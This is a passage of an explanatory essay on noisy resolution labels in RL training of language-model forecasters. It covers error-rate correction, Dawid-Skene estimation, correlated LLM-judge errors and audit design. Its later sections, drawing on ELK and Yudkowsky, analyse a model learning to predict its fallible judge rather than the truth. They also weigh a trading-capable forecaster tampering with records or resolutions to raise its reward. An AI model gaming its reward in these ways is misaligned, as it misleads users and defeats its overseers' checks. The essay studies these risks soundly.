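In forecasting, a wrong estimate of the error rates changes which forecast scores best. This does more harm than in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, where a wrong estimate only makes the updates too large or too small. The table shows the best forecast under the corrected score for various assumed error rates when 5% of labels are actually wrong in each direction.

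| True probability | No correction | Assumes 2% | Assumes 5% | Assumes 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 0.30 | 0.320 | 0.313 | 0.300 | 0.286 |

If the assumed error rate is too low, the forecast falls between *r* and *p*, which is still better than no correction. If it is too high, the model becomes overconfident. At an assumed rate of 8%, the model scores best by forecasting 0 for every event with a chance below 3.3% and 1 for every event with a chance above 96.7%.

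How much that matters depends on the score used to judge the model. For a 3% event, a forecast of 0 is closer to the true probability than the uncorrected 0.077, so it has a better expected Brier score against actual outcomes. Under the log score, even if the forecast of 0 is raised to 0.001, its expected loss is 0.208, compared with 0.155 for the uncorrected forecast. When the audit is small and the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, it makes sense to use error rates near the lower end of the interval.

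### When the rates vary

Correcting every question for the average error rate can make forecasts worse, even if that average is measured perfectly. In the earlier example with 900 clear questions and 100 vaguely worded ones, the overall error rate is 5%, but all the errors are on the vague questions. The clear questions need no correction, and applying the 5% rate to them lowers a correct forecast of 10% to 5.6% and a correct forecast of 4% to zero. On the vague questions, *r* is 0.5 and the correction leaves it at 0.5, so those forecasts don't improve.

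Separate rates for each kind of question would fix this in principle. The clear questions would need no correction, and the program would drop the vague ones, since their two error rates add up to one. For corporate sales with a 60% false-no rate and no false yeses, the corrected label for a recorded yes would be 2.5. But each kind of question would need its own audit, and 100 checks spread over six topics would leave about 17 for each. *Noise-corrected GRPO* allows the rates to vary by question in its theory but uses a single pair in its experiments, and *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* leaves errors that depend on the individual example as an open problem.

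Some corrections have worked on errors that weren't purely random. Gupta and Joshi's method needs only the rate at which a grader rejects correct answers, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of rejections to a second checker. When the rejections depended on an answer's formatting, the method raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. The same method failed in Zhu and Kang's tests, where the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes. Disputed resolutions are more like Zhu and Kang's case, because their errors depend on the question's wording and the later evidence.

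Rewards can also be corrected without assuming constant error rates, by adapting a payment rule from Liu and colleagues' replication project. The organizers could check only some claims, so they proposed paying out only on those and dividing each payment by the claim's chance of selection. If that chance is 5%, the payment is 20 times as large, and the expected payment is the same as if every claim were checked. A training program could audit a random 5% of resolutions and, wherever the audit found an error, add 20 times the difference between the correct reward and the recorded one. The expected reward would then be correct even if errors were more common on certain questions.

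The drawback is again variance. Among 1,000 questions about events with a 1% chance, a 5% false-yes rate would produce about 50 false yeses. The audit would find two or three of them on average, and the correction would subtract 20 recorded yeses for each one found. If the audit found only one, most of the error would remain. If it found five, the correction would subtract 100 yeses from a total of about 60.

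## Estimating how reliable each resolver is

Auditing a resolver to learn its error rates is slow. If several resolvers have answered the same questions, their agreements and disagreements are also evidence of which ones make errors, even when nobody knows any of the true answers. For example, a project might have a platform's ruling, a search service's answer and a few language models' answers for each question.

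### The Dawid-Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method. It was developed for medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unavailable. The model gives each case a hidden true answer and each observer a table of error rates. For a yes-or-no question, the table has a false-yes rate and a false-no rate. The model assumes that observers err independently given the true answer.

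The method alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the tables. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) set out a simple version in *Learning From Crowds*:

1. For each question, take the share of resolvers who answered yes as a first estimate of the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Use these probabilities to count each resolver's errors. A question with a probability of 2/3 counts as two thirds of a true yes and one third of a true no. The average probability across all questions becomes the prior, the chance of yes before anyone looks at the votes.
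3. Recalculate each question's probability from the prior and the new error tables, using Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose resolvers A, B and C err 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. They answer 1,000 questions, 300 of which have a true answer of yes, and each combination of votes occurs exactly as often as expected. The table shows the estimated false-no rates.

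| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 21% |
| 3 | 11% | 13% | 22% |
| Final | 5% | 10% | 20% |

In the first round, C appears least likely to miss a yes only because C answers yes most often. Later rounds of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure," correct this because A and B agree with each other more than either agrees with C.

The method needs at least three resolvers. Three resolvers can vote in eight combinations, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns: the prior and two error rates for each resolver. Two resolvers give only three numbers for five unknowns. Even with three resolvers, the model fits equally well if yes and no are swapped throughout. Starting the fit from the vote shares normally leads to the version in which most resolvers do better than chance.

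### One yes against two noes

Suppose A answers yes on some question while B and C answer no. With a prior of 0.30, the two possible explanations have these probabilities:

- The true answer is yes, and B and C are wrong: 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0057.
- The true answer is no, and A is wrong: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.0252.

The chance of yes is 0.0057/(0.0057 + 0.0252), or 18%. Majority voting would simply record a no and lose the remaining doubt.

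A's yes multiplies the odds of yes by 19, B's no divides them by 9, and C's no divides them by 4. If C merely copies B, C's vote adds no information, so the division by 4 should be left out and the chance of yes is 47.5%. The votes are the same in both cases, so the right probability depends on how C reached its vote.

### Hard questions and better priors

The basic model gives a resolver the same error rates on every question. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for each question. The probability that a resolver answers correctly is

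1/(1 + e^(−*αβ*)),

where *α* is the resolver's skill and *β* is the question's easiness. A resolver with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when *β* = 1, but only 55% of the time when *β* = 0.1.

In a simulation with easy and hard images, this model inferred 4.5% of labels wrongly, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper describes 25 good labelers for every bad one, but the ratio was presumably the reverse, since majority voting would otherwise make almost no errors. The test therefore shows that the model has an advantage when a few good labelers are hidden among many bad ones.

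In this model, greater difficulty only makes resolvers guess more. A resolver with positive skill is right at least half the time on every question, however hard. The model can't represent a question where the wording, or something like a late corporate disclosure, could lead good resolvers to the same wrong answer.

Raykar and colleagues instead trained a classifier at the same time as the error tables, and used its prediction for each case as that case's prior. Separate priors matter in forecasting because some events are far more likely than others. If a program applied a prior of 30% to questions about events with a 5% chance, the average estimate from resolvers A, B and C on those questions would be 7.7%. With the correct prior, it would be 5%.

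Training the classifier and the tables together also worked better than estimating the answers first and then training on them. On mammograms with five simulated radiologists, the joint method ranked a random malignant region above a random benign one 90.5% of the time, against 88.4% for the two-stage method and 91.5% for a classifier trained on biopsy results. This test was easier because the simulated radiologists fit the model's assumptions. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the joint method scored 87.9%, majority voting 82.8% and training on biopsy results 90.9%, though with so few lesions the differences could be due to chance.

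In a forecasting project, the language model's own forecast could serve as the prior. This preserves well-documented upsets, unlike the relabeling that erases them. For example, if the forecast is 5% and A, B and C all answer yes, the estimate is 97%. When the forecasts and error tables are right, the estimates also average to *p*, the true probability of the event.

The danger is greater with only one resolver per question. If the forecast is 1% and A alone answers yes, the estimated probability that the true answer is yes is 16%. Whether that discount is sensible depends on A's error rate, which can't be determined from a single set of answers, because a flexible forecaster can fit the same answers with higher forecasts and a lower error rate.

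### Errors that resolvers share

The estimates in the copying example get worse when the program also has to estimate the error rates. If C always copies B, the two always agree, and Dawid-Skene's assumption of independent errors can fit that only if neither ever errs. The method would therefore give B and C error rates of zero and count every disagreement as an error by A. A, the best resolver, would appear to err on 14% of questions. On the question where only A answered yes, the estimated chance of yes would be 0 instead of 47.5%.

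Agreement among resolvers reveals the truth only if their errors are independent given the true answer. Otherwise, a shared misreading looks like reliability. With three resolvers, the model has seven unknowns to fit to seven independent frequencies, which leaves no data to test the assumption. A fourth resolver makes some tests possible, because there are then 15 independent frequencies and only nine unknowns. These tests can detect a pair that agrees too often, but they can't detect an error that every resolver makes, because the votes are the same as when every resolver is correct. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that independence fails for radiologists, since almost all of them recognize an advanced cancer.

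Language models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families sets of 1,000 short reasoning problems. Most asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles deciding whether a news report satisfies a question's criteria. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

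*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. On the main set the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 problems, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of those errors may be defensible readings, because people disagreed about many of the problems. But on the problems where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent votes.

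Dawid-Skene did not solve the problem. It was right 70.7% of the time on the main set, compared with 72.0% for majority voting, and 89.5% of the time on another set, compared with 88.7%. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bosse and colleagues built a resolver from newer models of the same two families. Its Claude tiebreaker sided with the Gemini majority in 74% of the cases where there was a majority. That could mean the majority was usually right or that the two families make similar mistakes.

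By the same formula, the three models that Kota tested on Kalshi questions counted as about 1.4 independent votes. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. The search results implied cuts of about $825 billion but included no explicit statement that a bill had become law. All three models answered no for that reason, but Kalshi resolved the question as yes.

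Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning before a second vote, and accuracy fell from 83% to 76%. The models changed 45 correct answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to correct ones, a net loss of two among more than 3,500 answers, so the persuasive wrong arguments that Kota blames can't explain most of the drop. Differences in the first round may account for it. Discussion still makes votes less independent, so a program that plans to estimate error tables should record each answer before any discussion.

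Replacing some language models with another kind of automated judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialized decision models. It lists literal reading, unstated conventions and shared training as possible causes, but its data could not distinguish between them.

Another approach, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), models the shared causes directly. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden influences, such as a preference for long answers. It estimates these factors from how the scores vary together, and it reduced error by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks. For continuous scores, it by default treats the factor that accounts for the most shared variation as true quality, on the assumption that quality influences judges more than any bias does. On disputed resolutions,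 the strongest shared factor might be a habit of reading rules literally. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples where the assumption may fail.

### From an estimate to a training label

A program can train on the estimated probability, called a soft label. It can also round the estimate to yes or no, give uncertain questions less weight, or exclude them. The table shows the forecast with the best expected proper score under each choice, assuming that resolvers A, B and C are independent, their error rates are known, and the prior for each kind of event is correct.

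| Treatment | 30% events | 5% events |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31.3% | 8.0% |
| Soft label | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| Rounded to the likelier answer | 28.9% | 4.8% |
| Rounded, with uncertain answers weighted less | 28.7% | 3.9% |
| Unanimous questions only | 30.1% | 5.1% |

Soft labels recover the true probability because each one keeps the right amount of uncertainty, so they average out correctly over many questions. Rounding discards that uncertainty, usually in favor of no when events are rare. Weighting each label by the gap between the probabilities of yes and no makes this worse in the example, because yes answers to unlikely questions are less certain than no answers and so get less weight.

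Excluding questions on which the resolvers disagree works well in the example only because they disagree equally often about true yeses and true noes. If they disagreed on half of the true yeses but only a tenth of the true noes, and the unanimous answers were all correct, the model would learn 19% instead of 30%. It is better to exclude only questions that have no determinate answer.

Soft labels are easy to use with the Brier score. For a soft label *μ*, the program weights the penalty for yes by *μ* and the penalty for no by 1 − *μ*, then adds the two. The result is (*f* − *μ*)² plus a constant, where *f* is the forecast. For software that accepts only yes or no, Raykar and colleagues suggest representing a label of 0.8 by eight copies marked yes and two marked no. In GRPO, the program should instead average the rewards before computing advantages, so that every answer in a group is scored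 against the same soft label.

A soft label of 0.18 describes the remaining doubt about whether the event happened, not how likely it was beforehand. If the votes were unanimous and the resolvers nearly perfect, the label would be close to 0 or 1 even for an event that nobody could have predicted.

The benefit also depends on the error model. If C copies B and the program doesn't account for it, the soft label of zero in the earlier example is as wrong as any hard label and appears just as certain.

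### Market prices as a further witness

Training can use an early market price as an estimate of the event's probability and a late one as evidence of what happened.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue for using early market prices as labels for rare kinds of event, such as American presidential elections. There are too few of these events for the luck in single outcomes to average out, and the price on the day of the forecast can be much closer to the true probability than one outcome is. When there are many similar events, Lee and colleagues prefer outcomes as labels, because errors in market prices then matter more than luck.

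If an event has a 30% chance, a single outcome has an expected squared error of 0.21 as an estimate of that chance. A price that is always 10 percentage points off has a squared error of 0.01. Averaging *N* independent outcomes reduces their expected squared error to 0.21/*N*, so the average becomes more accurate than the price after about 21 similar events, provided that the records are correct.

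A model trained only on prices would struggle to beat the market, so Lee and colleagues recommend combining prices with outcomes. They describe an earlier scheme that counts a forecast as correct if it equals the price or is up to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. At a price of 60%, forecasts from 60% to 75% count as correct if the question resolves yes. A forecast equal to the price is correct whichever way the question resolves, so the scheme still pulls the model toward the market. Other options are to penalize the model for departing from the price, less heavily in thinly traded markets, or to give it the price as an input.

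If the program uses a weighted average of the market price and the recorded outcome as a soft label, the best forecast is the same weighted average of the price and *r*, the probability that the recorded outcome is yes. Including prices reduces the effect of chance on the labels, but it removes resolver error only to the extent that traders ignore that error when they trade.

Lee and colleagues also suggest using later prices as labels for questions that have no recorded outcome yet. They argue that a price close to 0 or 1 is a good guide to the outcome if the market is well calibrated. But the payout depends on the ruling, so a price near closing forecasts the ruling. In the Strategy case, Polymarket's note sent the price of yes from about 80 cents to below one cent, although the sale had happened. A program that used the final price as a second source would have counted it as strong evidence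 for the wrong answer.

Dawid-Skene would make that mistake on a large scale. Closing prices nearly always match rulings, so the method would treat both as almost always correct and attribute any disagreement to errors by the other resolvers. It is safer to count the ruling and the closing price as one source. The same problem can affect automated resolvers, since Kota reports that UMA's resolution bot checks its answers against live Polymarket prices.

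Prices from before the event are more useful as priors. If traders gave an event a 10% chance a month earlier, the program can start from a probability of 0.10 and update it using the resolvers' votes. Late prices can still help choose which questions to audit. For example, if a price rises sharply after a company filing and then collapses after a note about the rules, an auditor should read the filing.

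### Designing the audit

A small audit can detect a copied vote. In the example where C copies B, A disagrees with the other two on 14% of questions and is right about 68% of the time when it does. Dawid-Skene would estimate that A is never right in these cases. An auditor who checked 20 of these disagreements would find A right in about 14, which is enough to reject the estimated error tables.

Whitehill and colleagues describe a simple way to add audited answers to this kind of model. The program sets the prior for each audited question close to 0 or 1, so that the votes can no longer change its answer, and then estimates the error tables as usual. With enough audited questions, a project can also drop the independence assumption and estimate the soft label for each combination of votes directly. If A answered yes and the others no, the estimate is the share of audited questions with those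 votes whose true answer was yes. If C copied B, that share would be about 47.5%, whether or not anyone had noticed the copying. The estimate applies only to questions with a similar prior, and each combination of votes needs its own sample.

Disagreements are a good place to look for errors, but they are not enough. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common measure of disagreement is zero whenever a panel is unanimous, whether the panel is right or wrong. In Kota's data, the models' stated confidence helps to find the unanimous errors:

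| Group | Questions | Errors against Kalshi's rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagreed | 211 | 89 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 102 |
| Unanimous, higher confidence | 563 | 12 |

Checking only the disagreements would find 89 of the 203 errors. Also checking the unanimous answers with lower confidence would bring the total to 191. Confidence may be less informative for other models. The remaining 12 errors are known only because Kota already had Kalshi's answers. An auditor without an answer key would need to check a random sample of the unanimous, high-confidence answers to know that their error rate was low.

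For a fixed number of checks, an auditor gets the most precise estimate of the overall error rate by sampling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. With 200 checks and the groups above, that means randomly choosing about 57 disagreements, 98 unanimous answers with lower confidence and 45 with higher confidence. The estimate would be about as precise as one from 300 checks chosen at random from the whole set. The auditor would first have to guess each group's error rate, perhaps from a small pilot.

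The analysis must also weight each group by its true size. In this design, about 24% of the checked questions would contain errors, although the overall error rate is 17%. A program that used the unweighted 24% would overcorrect its labels.

In Bosse and colleagues' set of 1,499 questions, an auditor could check all 131 disagreements and a random 100 of the 1,368 unanimous answers in about 50 hours. Even if the auditor found no errors in the random sample, the 3% limit for a clean sample of that size would still allow about 41 wrong unanimous answers. The random sample therefore limits how accurate the project can claim its labels are, even though checking it finds fewer errors per hour than checking the disagreements.

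The auditor also needs the option of annulling a question. Dawid-Skene can handle more than two answers, but it can't infer an answer that no resolver ever gives. On their own, Bosse and colleagues' Gemini agents would have annulled nothing, but the expert annulled three of the sampled questions, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the permitted sources did not publish the required figures. Using only the agents' votes, Dawid-Skene would have assigned each of those three questions a probability of yes instead of annulling it.

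An audit is most useful when the auditor doesn't share the resolvers' sources or habits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate weaker models because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. A language model checking other language models could likewise miss the errors it shares with them. A human auditor who sees the votes first may defer to them, so the auditor should start from the question and the primary evidence, and record an answer before seeing how anyone else resolved it.

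## Learning to predict the resolver instead of the event

Some wrong resolutions come from a resolver's habits. Galaxy reports that UMA's voters have never overturned one of Polymarket's clarifications, and the language models in Kota's examples answered no when they had no direct evidence either way. A model trained on thousands of such resolutions could learn to predict these habits as well as the events. Resolver prediction means forecasting what the resolver will record when that differs from what will happen.

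Random errors cause a simpler kind of miscalibration, because they shift the best-scoring forecast by the same amount for all equally likely events. A model can learn that shift without learning anything about how the resolver works. A model that predicts the resolver gives different forecasts for equally likely events. In the earlier examples, the televised match and the corporate sale both had a 30% chance, but the forecast was 0.30 for the match and 0.12 for the sale, which the company might disclose too late.

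### One bridge, two resolvers

Suppose a question asks whether a new bridge will open to traffic by June 30. The plain meaning is that ordinary drivers can cross it by then, but under the question's rules the answer is yes if the transport department's website lists the bridge as open by the deadline. One resolver applies the rules literally and checks the website. The other goes by headlines, which report a bridge as open as soon as a minister cuts the ribbon.

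| By June 30 | Chance | Open to drivers | Literal ruling | Headline ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers can cross and the website is up to date | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drivers can cross but the website is out of date | 10% | Yes | No | Yes |
| A minister cuts the ribbon but drivers have to wait until July | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these happens | 30% | No | No | No |
| Total chance of yes | | 50% | 40% | 70% |

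A forecaster predicting the event gives 50% whoever the resolver is, while one predicting the ruling gives 40% for the literal resolver and 70% for the one who follows headlines. Switching resolvers moves the forecast of the ruling by 30 points, but it should not change anyone's belief about the bridge. If the department's web team went on strike, the chance of a literal yes would fall while the chance of drivers crossing stayed the same. If engineers found cracks in a pillar, all three probabilities would fall.

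Training on the literal resolver's answers rewards a forecast of 0.40, and training on the other resolver's answers rewards 0.70. If each resolves half the questions and the model can't tell which one will rule, the forecast that scores best is 0.55. That is close to the true probability of 0.50 only because the two resolvers err in opposite directions.

In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes a similar choice in a real market, where contracts on Venezuela's presidential election attracted more than $6 million in trades. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. To predict how the contracts would resolve, even someone who knew how Venezuelans had voted would have needed to know whether the resolver would follow official information or a consensus of credible reporting.

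### Four premises

The argument that training leads to resolver prediction has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on the resolution.
2. Resolutions depart from events in regular ways.
3. The question's text, or the news the model reads with it, shows where they are likely to depart.
4. The model has enough data and capacity to learn the pattern.

If all four are true, training favors the resolver's answer over the event whenever the two differ. The incentive can be large on the affected questions. For the corporate sale, forecasting 0.12 instead of 0.30 lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.18², or about 0.032, which is more than the average gain of Turtel and colleagues' best ensemble over the untrained model. But if only 1% of questions were like the sale, learning the resolver's habit would improve the overall score by about 0.0003, too little to notice in a comparison of models.

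The reward almost always depends on the resolver's answer rather than the event itself, because the training program has access only to recorded answers. Projects that use audited labels or early market prices are partial exceptions. Standard GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, so a model that started with a good estimate of the event may not move all the way to the resolver's answer.

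Regular departures exist, but nobody has measured what share of wrong resolutions they account for. Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end. Its rules relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't show the shutdown as over until November 13, and traders who had bet on the 12th lost. If the agency were always a day late, every contract of this kind would have the same error, but one late update isn't enough to show that it is.

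A question's text often contains a lot of information about the resolver. The rules of Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30*, about a town in eastern Ukraine, name a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, as the primary source. They explain how to read the map's shading and allow a thin strip of grey along the town's border. Once Russia has captured the whole town, a later loss of control doesn't matter. A model that reads these rules can infer that the ruling will depend on how the map is shaded, and that the shading may only need to last briefly.

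Wen and colleagues found that wording only weakly predicts disputes, but that doesn't test this premise. If the rules name a website that updates late, the label can be misleading without any dispute, because everyone can agree that the rules name that website. A better reason to doubt the premise is that the rules can change. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications on Polymarket, and a model that forecasts before a clarification appears can't use it.

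A model needs more data to learn a resolver's smaller habits. If questions about corporate sales with a 30% chance of happening resolve yes only 12% of the time, about 26 examples are enough for the gap to equal two standard errors. If they resolve yes 27% of the time, it takes about 930. These figures assume that somebody already knows the true chance and which questions to group together. A model has to find the pattern among many others, and Levy's experiment suggests that a small model may learn nothing useful from 512 random outcomes. A model trained on a few thousand questions will probably learn only large habits that affect common kinds of question.

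Pretraining could shorten the process because the data may already include a platform's documentation and traders' arguments about old disputes. Training on the reward would then only have to teach the model to use that information. The model in *Do Your Own Research* already examined the rules closely when it lowered its forecast for a meeting between Trump and Iran. This is ordinary good forecasting when the rules match the plain meaning of the question, but when they don't, it leads the model to predict the resolver instead of the event.

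### The translator and the simulator

The general worry is older than these forecasting models. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. If the plan would let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, the predicted video still appears to show the diamond. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the swap somewhere in its calculations.

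To ask whether the diamond is still there, the owners add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on simple scenes in which a person can tell what happened. Two different reporters could do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever the person is right, but when a fake diamond would fool the person, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

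If the person ever mislabels a scene in a predictable way, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues write that learning the translator "in some sense" requires zero systematic error. A training method that already favored the translator could tolerate a few mistakes, but they estimate that if it needed 10,000 examples, the labels' error rate would have to be well below one in 10,000. The automated resolver that Bosse and colleagues checked had an estimated error rate of about 500 in 10,000.

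*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) had made a similar argument about teaching an AI system to recognize strawberries. A person presses a button when they see a strawberry on a pedestal, so each label depends on the strawberry, the person's judgment and the movement of a hand. If the person slips on a banana peel and hits the button by accident, no fact about strawberries can explain that label, so the most accurate model of the labels has to include banana peels. In forecasting, the recorded answer likewise depends on the event, the news reports about it and somebody's reading of the rules.

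The comparison with forecasting is close in that a fallible judge supplies the labels in both cases, and a model of the judge fits those labels at least as well as a model of the world. The difference between the two models can matter even if every training label is correct. Suppose all the training questions concern public events, so that "Will it happen?" and "Will credible sources report it?" always have the same answer. A user who later asks whether a government will secretly test a weapon needs an answer to the first question, but nothing in training favored answering that question over the second.

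The comparison fails in other respects. The predictor in the vault already has the information about the swap, and the difficulty is getting it out. A forecaster has only a probability for next month's events, so it can predict the resolver without concealing anything. Evidence about a forecast event also tends to accumulate, and an auditor can read a company's filing months later, whereas no human can check the hard cases in the vault. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with unambiguous answers, which excludes disputes over whether a jacket is a suit, where there may be no event outcome to report.

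Their method also limits the analogy, because they reject a training strategy if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails. That is sensible when planning for very capable systems, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. Still, simple incentives have been hard to get right even in theory. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, in the hope of favoring the translator. A simulator could get the same reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and varying its answers among situations that fit the video.

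### Objections

Resolution errors may be too rare or too random for a model to learn. Traders dispute only about 1% of Polymarket's proposals, and automated resolvers seem to get about 5% of answers wrong.

The objection holds for random slips, but even when the overall error rate is low, half the labels can be wrong on a recognizable kind of question, as in the earlier example of vague wording. Platforms also reuse wording, as Polymarket did in its series of contracts on Strategy's bitcoin, so one resolver's habit can affect a whole series. Models probably won't learn rarer habits. They are therefore likely to predict the resolver on common types of question but not on most others.

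Another objection is that events are simpler to model than resolvers. To forecast a ruling, a model has to understand both the event and the person or program that will judge it, so training might favor predicting the event. This could keep a forecaster from learning to predict the resolver when errors are very rare, much as Christiano and colleagues expect a training method that favors the translator to work despite a few bad labels.

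But the extra complexity can be as small as one short rule added to a model of events, such as "if nobody reports it, expect a no." Pretraining also teaches language models a lot about how people read and argue, so they don't have to build a model of a human resolver from scratch.

Sometimes the resolver is simpler than the event. Control of a town in a war can depend on scattered fighting that nobody sees clearly, while the map used to resolve the question has only a few colors. Christiano and colleagues describe a more abstract case using the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to fixed rules. The people in their example see only rough counts of live cells and think in terms of moving objects. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, but a simulator needs only the people's rough rules about how objects behave. As the patterns get larger,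 the translator can become more complicated than the simulator.

A trader is right to predict the ruling, because it decides who gets paid. Nechepurenko describes a final answer on the blockchain as a state of the mechanism and "not a claim about metaphysical truth." Hall proposes that contracts name a particular language model and prompt as the judge before trading opens. He writes, "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," since traders can account for its quirks.

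This objection is correct about trading. A trader who ignored how UMA votes would lose money to one who didn't. But the same forecast can mislead people who use it for other purposes. In the bridge example, a trucking company that planned its routes around the headline resolver's 70% would be badly misled. Hall acknowledges this problem, writing that when resolution goes wrong, prices become "a murky mix" of the event's probability and traders' beliefs about the ruling. His proposal would reduce arbitrary rulings, but it would also make the resolver easier to predict, because a fixed judge would repeat its quirks on every contract and anyone with access to it could study them in advance.

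Even traders have a reason to estimate the event and the ruling separately. If a platform changes its resolver, they can keep their forecast of the event and revise only their forecast of the ruling. A model that has learned a single combined estimate has to relearn it from new outcomes.

### From predicting to influencing

Turtel and colleagues expected resolution errors to create no incentive to interfere, because a model that can only read and answer has no way to change a ruling. That reasoning doesn't apply to a forecasting system that can also trade, post evidence in a dispute or propose a resolution. In Yudkowsky's example, a system that can act might make a plastic strawberry that fools the person, or build a small robot to press the button.

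Under the reward Afifi and colleagues use, a forecast of 0.90 earns 0.19 if the recorded outcome is no and 0.99 if it is yes. A system could raise its reward by making the event happen, but changing the record may be much easier. A system that predicts resolvers well would also be able to identify which records are easiest to change.

GRPO would reinforce such interference only weakly. All the answers in a group share one label, so an answer that helped change the record would have no advantage over one that made the same forecast without interfering. The incentive is more direct for a system rewarded with its own trading profits. The reports below show how people with money at stake can affect resolutions, or allegedly have, though none attributes its case to a trained forecaster.

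Malwa (2025) reports in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the price of yes in a Polymarket market on Ukraine's mineral deal rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, 2025. Many users suspected that a large holder of UMA tokens had manipulated the vote that resolved the market. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved too soon, but denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds.

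A pseudonymous user called Tenadome, in a post quoted in *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet*, rejected the story of an attack. Tenadome argued that the voters were the same large holders who vote in every dispute, that they didn't trade on Polymarket, and that they ignored a clarification to collect their rewards and avoid penalties. Liu and colleagues describe incentives that make this plausible, because UMA penalizes missed votes but its rewards may not cover the cost of checking a difficult question. Neither account has been proved, and the difference matters for training because a model could learn to predict habitually careless voting, whereas a bought vote depends on who holds a large position, which the question's text doesn't reveal.

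UMA relies on the expectation that corruption would lower the value of its token to deter people from buying votes. Liu and colleagues object that this loss has no fixed relation to what an attacker could gain from a particular market. They propose accepting a disputed question only when the tokens needed to control the vote are worth at least as much as the possible gain. They also propose a second review that can confiscate the tokens of anyone who backed a wrong answer.

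In November 2025, somebody changed the ISW map that Polymarket used to resolve bets on the war in Ukraine. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed a false Russian advance in Myrnohrad just before 10:48 UTC on November 15. A bet on the town's capture resolved, and the advance then disappeared from the map. ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" but dated it to the night of November 15–16, Eastern time, which began hours after the time 404 Media gives.

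Responsible Statecraft attributes the edit to an apparent intervention by an ISW staff member and notes that the institute's statement mentioned neither Polymarket nor gambling. The edit is therefore established, but its link to betting is inferred from the timing. On these accounts, the resolver read the map correctly, but the map showed an advance that had not happened, so the market resolved to yes when the true outcome was no. Because the rules named a single source, anyone who wanted to change the ruling also knew which source to alter.

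In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays one dollar if bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. The contract settles on a price feed that averages several exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. The jump was about four times as large when the contract's odds were close to even. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news about bitcoin would have had a more lasting effect.

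They classified about 1,600 periods with unusually heavy late trading as manipulated. When the late trading went against a side the market had given at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Hedging is a weak explanation for such trades, because a nearly decided contract leaves little risk to hedge.

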